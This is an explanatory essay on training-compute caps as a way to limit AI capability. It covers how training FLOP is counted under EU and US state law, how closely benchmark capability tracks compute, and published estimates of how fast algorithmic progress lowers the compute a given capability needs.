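# Training-compute caps as a limit on AI capability, and the algorithmic progress they leave unmeasured

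## What a training-compute cap limits

Developers train AI models by performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and this computing power is called *compute*. A training-compute cap sets a maximum number of operations for any single training run. It is meant to slow progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so limiting the size of a run should also limit what the resulting model can do.

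Methods also improve. Suppose a cap is set at 10^26 operations, and researchers then find a way to reach the same result with half the compute. Without exceeding the cap, a developer can now train a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^26 operations. This fall in the compute needed for a given capability is called algorithmic progress. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a 2026 essay by the Substack writer felipecalerof, argues that a limit on training runs would slow AI, because capability correlates so closely with compute, but that it "does not directly meter the speed at which algorithmic progress can continue". The essay acknowledges in a footnote that a cap might also delay the discovery of some methods, because they prove useful only in very large runs.

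### Counting the operations in a run

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s, operations per second, describes the speed of hardware.) For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a simple approximation gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

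Here P is the number of parameters, the values that the training process adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training, counting repeats. The factor of six comes from adding about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction to about four more when the training procedure works back through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 130 times as much compute.

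A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector could make this calculation from a data centre's logs without learning anything about the model's design. The Commission accepts either method if the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30%.

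Deciding which operations belong to the run is harder than doing the arithmetic. Training now includes pre-training on a mass of text, then fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. California's law counts the compute for all of these stages and any other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text produced by other models, unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

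Providers need not count compute used for safety evaluations or for training the auxiliary "reward models" that score answers during reinforcement learning. They also need not count the training of a parent model whose abilities they pass on to a new one by distillation. Under a cap with the same rules, a developer could use compute up to the limit on the parent and again on its successor. Providers may also leave out compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's example is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

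That last exclusion removes much of the work behind algorithmic progress from the count. This makes sense in a rule meant to identify powerful models, because an experiment that only taught researchers something added nothing to the model itself. The exclusion would matter much more in a rule meant to slow AI down. The wording also leaves unclear whether to count an experiment whose lessons an AI system draws and applies without human involvement.

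### Training, research and serving users

AI companies divide their compute between the final training run, research, and serving users. The final run, which includes pre-training and later training stages, produces the model that people will use. Research compute covers the rest of model development, including small experiments, trial runs, failed runs, synthetic data generation, and AI agents that do research work. Serving users, or *inference*, means running the finished model to answer requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses a coarser division into development and deployment phases, with both research and the final run in the development phase.

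A training-compute cap limits the final training run and any single experiment large enough to reach the cap, but not the number of smaller runs. A company could run a thousand experiments, each at a hundredth of the cap, and use ten times the cap on research without violating it. This is plausible because the final run accounts for only about a tenth of development compute, according to the estimate felipecalerof uses, which is based mainly on one company in one year.

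Other compute limits, often also called caps in the literature, would restrict the experiments too, because they apply to all of an actor's computing rather than to each training run separately. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) considers two of them. A "FLOP cap" limits the total operations that a researcher or developer may use in a period, for example 10^21 a month. A "hardware cap" limits the combined speed of the chips that they may own and use. A hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five H100s.

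In practice, these uses are hard to separate because the same chips can serve all of them. Generating synthetic data uses the hardware in much the same way as answering a customer, and so does running an AI agent that writes code for the next experiment. Developers produce synthetic data outside the final run, as part of research, but the Commission counts the compute used to generate it toward the model's training total if the data stays private. felipecalerof worries that a company under a research limit would relabel its research as inference. A single enormous run is harder to disguise, so the essay keeps a training-compute cap as a backstop to its preferred limit on research.

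### Caps, thresholds, taxes, pauses and moratoriums

A training-compute cap forbids developers from using more than a set amount of compute to train a model. A *compute threshold* uses the same unit and can use the same number, but developers who cross it may still train at any scale and only take on duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model.

A tax on compute also leaves every run legal but makes it more expensive. The choice between a cap and a tax depends partly on whether the government would rather know the size of the largest permitted run or the price it has added. Under a cap it has to guess the cost to industry, and under a tax it has to guess how far companies will cut back on training. felipecalerof argues that caps suit harms that arrive suddenly past some level of capability, while taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses. The essay also notes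 that a fixed tax rate restrains companies less each year, because they become willing to pay more as AI becomes more valuable.

A temporary pause halts some class of training for a set time, much like a cap fixed near the current frontier with an expiry date. A cap need not expire, and its level can rise on a schedule so that the frontier advances more slowly than it otherwise would. A moratorium on new data centres restricts training, research and the serving of users together, including for specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But under a moratorium, companies could still devote more of their existing chips to one very large training run, which a cap would prevent.

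### The thresholds now in law

The EU, California and New York have all written FLOP numbers into law. None of these numbers is a cap.

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is indicative, with exceptions in both directions. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold still listed on the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training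 starts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

These duties have applied since August 2025, with a later deadline for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

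California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the law, the largest developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents, maintain internal governance and protect whistleblowers, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also changed which developers bear the heaviest duties. It replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with California's revenue test of $500 million a year, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes.

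Keeping such numbers current is already a problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. The Commission can adjust the threshold for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but it is not obvious in which direction. Growing budgets push more ordinary models over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but algorithmic progress also lets a smaller run reach any given dangerous capability, which is a reason to lower it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising the threshold, because it is relative to the most advanced models of the day. A cap meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to be lowered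 as algorithms improve.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The best-known early proposal to restrict training appeared in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not specify a compute threshold in FLOP.

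Later work on compute governance proposed numerical limits. Sastry and colleagues (2024) listed compute caps among possible enforcement tools and suggested imposing them through physical limits on the networking between chips. The idea is that a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so chips that can connect only in small groups cannot carry one out. They offered this as an illustration, and disagreed among themselves about which of the listed tools would be desirable. Barnett cites proposals by Miotti and colleagues (2024) and Aguirre (2025) for thresholds above which governments would monitor training and potentially ban it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, has since drafted an international agreement that includes a cap.

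By 2026 the debate had shifted towards AI research itself. In July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found the term vague enough to cover many different policies. Under its own version, analysts would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff into deployment, new applications or safety work. The institute presents this partly as a way to avoid cruder measures, such as the ban on AI data centres that some have proposed. A training-compute cap would count as pacing, but the signatories are mainly concerned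 with the speed of AI research, which a cap on individual training runs affects only indirectly.

### Why regulators reach for compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for starting with compute when the aim is to control capability or the speed of research. Compute is detectable, because a frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre. It is excludable, because a government can prevent someone from obtaining chips, whereas an algorithm or a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. It is quantifiable, using the formulas above. Finally, a few firms dominate key steps in the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography used to print the finest circuits, so governments can intervene at a small number of points.

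All four advantages concern how easily a regulator can see and restrict compute, not how closely compute tracks what the regulator cares about. The same paper acknowledges that compute alone does not determine capability. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) expected restrictions on compute to slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it, because better algorithms would keep reducing the compute required.

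Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability. It tends to rise with capability and is easier to observe, whereas testing what the model can do would measure capability directly. The Commission calls the proxy "imperfect", and its guidelines give examples of the mismatch. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds the 10^23 threshold but is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold may be. The EU can tolerate such errors because it can correct them. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky. Misclassification also mostly means paperwork for the provider. A cap's errors would be more serious, because it would forbid harmless large models and permit dangerous small ones unless its drafters added similar corrections.

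A training run's FLOP count is not even a rough proxy for algorithmic progress. Measuring that progress requires comparing how much compute two generations of models needed to reach the same result. A regulator who counts only operations cannot distinguish between two runs of 10^25 FLOP three years apart, even if the second model is much more capable.

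## How closely capability follows training compute

Training compute became a proxy for capability because language models improve predictably as their training runs grow. Compute predicts capability closely within a family of models that share one training recipe, but much less closely between models from different developers. Several recent gains also came from sources that a count of training operations doesn't include.

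### Scaling laws

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its *loss*, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that loss fell along a power law:

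L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute, divided efficiently between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%. With ten times the compute, its loss would be 2.67 and the probability about 7%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute.

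Design choices mattered far less. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and saw only a slight effect on loss. They also accepted that the curve must flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it describes, with a formula that includes this limit:

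L = F + a / P^α + b / D^β

P and D are again parameters and training tokens. The two fractions shrink as a developer adds parameters or data, but F, the floor, stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended smaller models and more text. A developer who followed the new advice got a better model from the same number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses this benefit as a multiplier on compute that varies with the size of the run.

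Both laws describe the effect of changing only size. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers normally hold the architecture and training data constant when they fit a scaling law, and the fitted numbers can differ between architectures and size ranges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. A regulator can use it to estimate what a larger run would gain with present methods, but it has no term for later improvements in those methods.

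### From prediction error to test scores

Governments care about what a model can do, which an 11% fall in loss does not measure directly. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure it more closely. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models' benchmark scores for the research institute Epoch AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. On both tests, newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same compute. The trends leave out some of the best performers, including OpenAI's o1, because compute estimates for them were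 not available.

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. To compare models over a longer period, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) rates the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

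The fitting procedure used no information about training compute, yet the capability scores it produced rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope within each of three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, because the models in each generation shared a recipe. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so closing that gap with compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much as GPT-4 used. This estimate is loose, since the steepest of the three Llama slopes implies about 200 times and the shallowest about 6,000.

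The scale also matches a more practical measure, the *time horizon* estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 between capability on their scale and the logarithm of the time horizon, meaning that a fitted line accounts for 85% of the variation. This agreement between the two measures does not show how much of either comes from compute.

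### Correlation across years

When the models of 2020 are compared with those of 2026, the ones with more training compute are much more capable, but they are also newer. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compares 757 models, release date alone puts the models in nearly the right order of capability, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Compute, data, staff and spending all grew over these years, and methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of about 140% a year since ChatGPT. When capability is plotted against compute for models from different years, the slope therefore includes the effects of everything that changed alongside compute.

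Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows fivefold a year while better methods double what each operation achieves. Compute takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, and in that time better methods multiply its effect by another 2.7. A plot of capability against compute over that period will therefore show the gain from a 27-fold increase in effective compute as if it came from a tenfold increase. Epoch AI gives a related warning that correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on how wide a range of models was tested.

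The confusion also affects estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually infer this progress from the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so if they credit too much to compute, they underestimate the contribution of better methods.

### Correlation within one model family

Comparing models that differ only in size removes most of this problem. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They plotted the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute, which spanned about four orders of magnitude. They fitted one slope to all 30 points but gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope accounted for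 91% of the variation that the starting levels did not explain.

The fit flattened among the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data than is optimal for their size under the 2022 formula. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the figure rose to 95%. They did not consider the evidence decisive. It covers two model families, and they inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them on METR's tasks.

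The correlation within a model family is the most relevant one for judging a cap, because it isolates how much capability a developer loses by training a smaller model with the same methods. That loss is large and fairly predictable. But a regulator sees models from many companies, with different data and engineering.

### Correlation among models of the same period

The most detailed attempt to separate these influences is a regression by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The equation is:

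log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period term compares three successive release periods, the first a year long and the others nine months each, to capture methods the whole field shares. The developer term captures advantages one company keeps across its models, such as better data or engineering. Any remaining difference is attributed to the individual model.

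| Sample | Models | Gain in log-odds per tenfold compute (β) | R² of the whole equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Major developers, smaller runs | 61 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Major developers, larger runs | 61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

A gain of 0.79 takes a model from 50% to about 69%. Mertens and colleagues then divided the explained variation among the terms. Across all models, compute accounted for 32% of the differences in performance, and the equation left 47% unexplained. Depending on the sample, developer effects accounted for 14 to 34% and shared methods for 3 to 10%. The share for methods is small partly because the runs differed so much in size. A model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times the compute of one at the 5th. Shared methods still made compute about 7.5 times as effective over the same period.

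Compute is thus the largest single factor, but other causes account for most of the variation between models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A regulator who knows only that one model used three times the compute of another can say little about which is better. The lower slope among large runs also matters, because a cap would apply there. It could be lower because returns diminish or because the data are poor. Outsiders often have to guess the compute of large proprietary models, and errors in those guesses flatten a regression line.

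In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, defined as the score only the top 2% of models would exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. They fitted these curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The curves held steady on four of six benchmarks, but later models kept exceeding them in mathematics. On later models, predictions based on compute had about a fifth less error than a single fixed score for all model sizes. A compute limit would have bounded scores on MMLU-Pro more reliably than scores in mathematics, where better training after pre-training kept raising the scores of the same base models.

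### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, trained with about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. It scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.49 above GPT-4 and slightly more than the 0.39 increase that the Llama slopes predict for ten times the compute, although many people found the model disappointing. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, compared GPT-4.5 with eight Llama 3 models and also found it on or above the trend.

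GPT-5, released that August, scored 2.65. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, especially the reinforcement learning that produces *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, though the figure varies by benchmark. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves what previously took $200 million and $2 million.

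GPT-5 weakens the correlation between training compute and capability because it is better than GPT-4.5 but used less compute in its final training run. It doesn't undermine the legal definition of training compute, which already includes post-training but excludes much of the research behind a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

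### More computation per answer

Reasoning models also improve with more computation after training. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy on a technical benchmark rose with both more training and more computation per answer. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* noted at the time that the chart gave no absolute amounts of compute and that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

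Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute save about one order of magnitude of inference compute. By that estimate, a developer limited to a hundredth of the training compute might compensate by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. Because of the extra compute per answer, this approach would suit a few valuable problems better than a service with millions of users.

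The same trained model can earn different scores depending on how long it runs, so its training FLOP count doesn't correspond to a single level of capability. This weakens both the correlation and the definition. The EU's threshold covers only training compute, as did the reporting rule in a US executive order that has since been revoked. Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability empirically false at the frontier. The regressions support rejecting "determines", but they still show compute as the strongest measured influence. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a simple fix, which is to use a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. To calculate that sum, a regulator would have to choose how much inference to assume.

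Capability has also become harder to put on one scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses scores on four benchmarks and reports that one underlying factor outweighed the next by 15 to 1 in 2023 and early 2024, but by 1.8 to 1 since late 2024. The second factor separates models strong at long reasoning from those strong at recall. Four benchmarks are weak evidence, but current rankings show a similar split. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, while Fable led in software engineering.

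### Small models that learn from large ones

In *distillation*, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". This training run may be tiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its model V3 to give it much of the mathematical and coding ability of its reasoning model R1, although V3 had already been through a large pre-training run. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, distillation typically beats reinforcement learning and costs much less.

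Distillation weakens the correlation mainly because the compute used to train the teacher model is usually left out of the student's total. If it were included, many small models that seem unusually efficient would look ordinary. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, so part of Microsoft's estimated 60-fold efficiency advantage over small developers may be compute that someone else used. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

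The problem is more serious for the legal definition. The EU's count excludes the compute used to train the teacher model, and including it would raise awkward questions because a large teacher may have hundreds of students, some of them trained by other companies on answers bought through an ordinary account. Distillation and other efficiency gains also spread capabilities quickly. Epoch AI found that it takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer.

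### Better software around an unchanged model

A developer can also improve the program that runs a model without changing the model itself. Such software, often called *scaffolding*, lets a model use tools, keep notes, check its work and try again. Ansari argues that the resulting agent's capability comes as much from the scaffolding as from the model. By contrast, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, judged more than a year ago in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) that scaffolding had until then added very little in general autonomous software engineering, but that it might matter more once AI systems built their own scaffolds.

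This effect falls outside the definition because writing a better program around a model involves no training. It also adds noise to the correlation. Many of the benchmark results that Ho and colleagues collected came from outside sources that did not all use the same scaffold, so two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

### Whether large runs still mark the frontier

Defenders of the proxy can accept all these cases and still argue that the most capable models need the largest runs. Distillation supports this argument, since a student model needs a teacher model that already has the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art. A cap on the compute used to train teachers would therefore limit what students could learn from them.

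From their regression, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, the best models in the study's first and last periods, which is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared methods added 0.7 and developer advantages added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

That result depends heavily on the website LifeArchitect.ai's estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is probably much too high. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's at 10^27 FLOP. GPT-4.5, at ten times GPT-4's compute, would then be near 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of the figure in the regression. If the slope stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall to about 1.6, or two-thirds of the gain,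 and GPT-4.5's unusual inefficiency would almost disappear. Compute remained the main source of frontier growth when Mertens and colleagues removed all the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, so that finding is more reliable than the exact percentage.

They also excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer. When they included the ten they had identified, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale. This partly explains why Redwood Research, which did consider reasoning models, concluded the opposite, that most progress in the two years to May 2025 came from better algorithms. Redwood acknowledges that it made this estimate by eye, without a regression.

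The pause in run sizes may have been temporary. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. He did not expect such a run before 2027. While post-training made up a small part of total compute, developers could improve models with less additional compute by expanding it than by enlarging the whole run. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI thought could last little more than a year. After that, developers would again have to enlarge the whole run to keep improving models at the same rate. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

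However, a larger training run has not guaranteed a better model. xAI's Grok 4 had an exceptionally large one, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, Transformer reports. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A cap set at three times GPT-4's training compute in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the models that led the field until September 2025, if developers had still discovered the methods used to train them.

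## What algorithmic progress is and how fast it runs

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2023 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scores 60% on a benchmark. A year later, another developer uses better methods and reaches 60% with 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for that score has fallen to a third, so *algorithmic efficiency*, written A, has risen from 1 in the base year to 3. Multiplying A by training compute, C, gives *effective compute*:

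E = C × A

If the second developer now uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run with the new methods, E is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model should be about as capable as one trained with that much compute using 2023 methods.

Treating A as a single number is a simplification. Some improvements save more in a large run than in a small one, so A can depend on the size of the run and on the older method chosen for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an extreme example, a series of ever larger models that use a refined version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with the LSTM, an older design, but does not rise at all compared with ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as those at every size. Savings from different improvements also overlap. Combining the improvements tested in the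 study made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicted 21.7 times.

### What the term covers

Algorithmic progress includes almost anything that lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer training operations. Redwood Research lists changes that reduce prediction error, such as better architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and a better mix of training text. It also lists changes that can improve performance on tasks without improving prediction, such as reinforcement learning and scaffolding. The measure excludes some valuable software, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to run one part of a transformer. FlashAttention saves time and energy but doesn't change the FLOP count, so it affects neither C nor A.

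The term "algorithmic progress" is "probably a bit of a misnomer", according to a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, because much of the gain may come from better data. The newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they cared about. They also used distillation, an early example being DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The newsletter's preferred term is therefore "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data.

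Researchers have not settled how much of the gain comes from data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the creators of a new dataset claimed a tenfold gain. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

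Savings from algorithms and from datasets loosen a cap on operations in the same way. The difference matters more for how those savings accumulate and spread. Redwood Research points out that an algorithm can come down to a few ideas or a small amount of code, while a company that buys data, or pays people to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, must keep spending to get more, which makes purchased data similar to compute in that respect.

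### The main estimates

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected prediction errors for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the 2022 scaling law in which time stands in for better methods. In place of the number of parameters, P, and training tokens, D, they used effective quantities that grow each year even if the real ones stay the same:

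P_eff = P × e^(g₁t) and D_eff = D × e^(g₂t)

Here t is the number of years since the base year, and g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates that best fit the errors. Since training compute is proportional to P × D, algorithmic efficiency after t years is A = e^((g₁ + g₂)t). They found that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

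Ho and colleagues (2025) used the capability scale that they had built from 38 benchmarks. Their equation is:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k from the three generations of Llama models average 0.168. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. Using k from each Llama generation separately gives central estimates of four, five and 20 for this factor, and the full range of uncertainty runs from one to 50.

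*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. For each of several levels, it fits a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that set a new low for that compute, which avoids estimating a slope for compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The post's final estimate, after considering other evidence, is 20-fold a year.

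*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested older and newer methods experimentally instead of comparing published models. Its results, extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period, though they cautioned that they had not directly observed a gain that large in their data.

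| Source | Basis | Central estimate per year | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3× | About 1.8–5.3× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | Sensitive to the extrapolation |
| Redwood Research (May 2025) | Judgement, including post-training | 4.5× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
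| MIRI (December 2025) | Benchmarks, cheapest model at each level | 16–60× | 2–200× around an overall view of 20× |
| Epoch AI newsletter (2026) | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

These differences compound quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024 if progress were threefold a year, and three if it were 60-fold.

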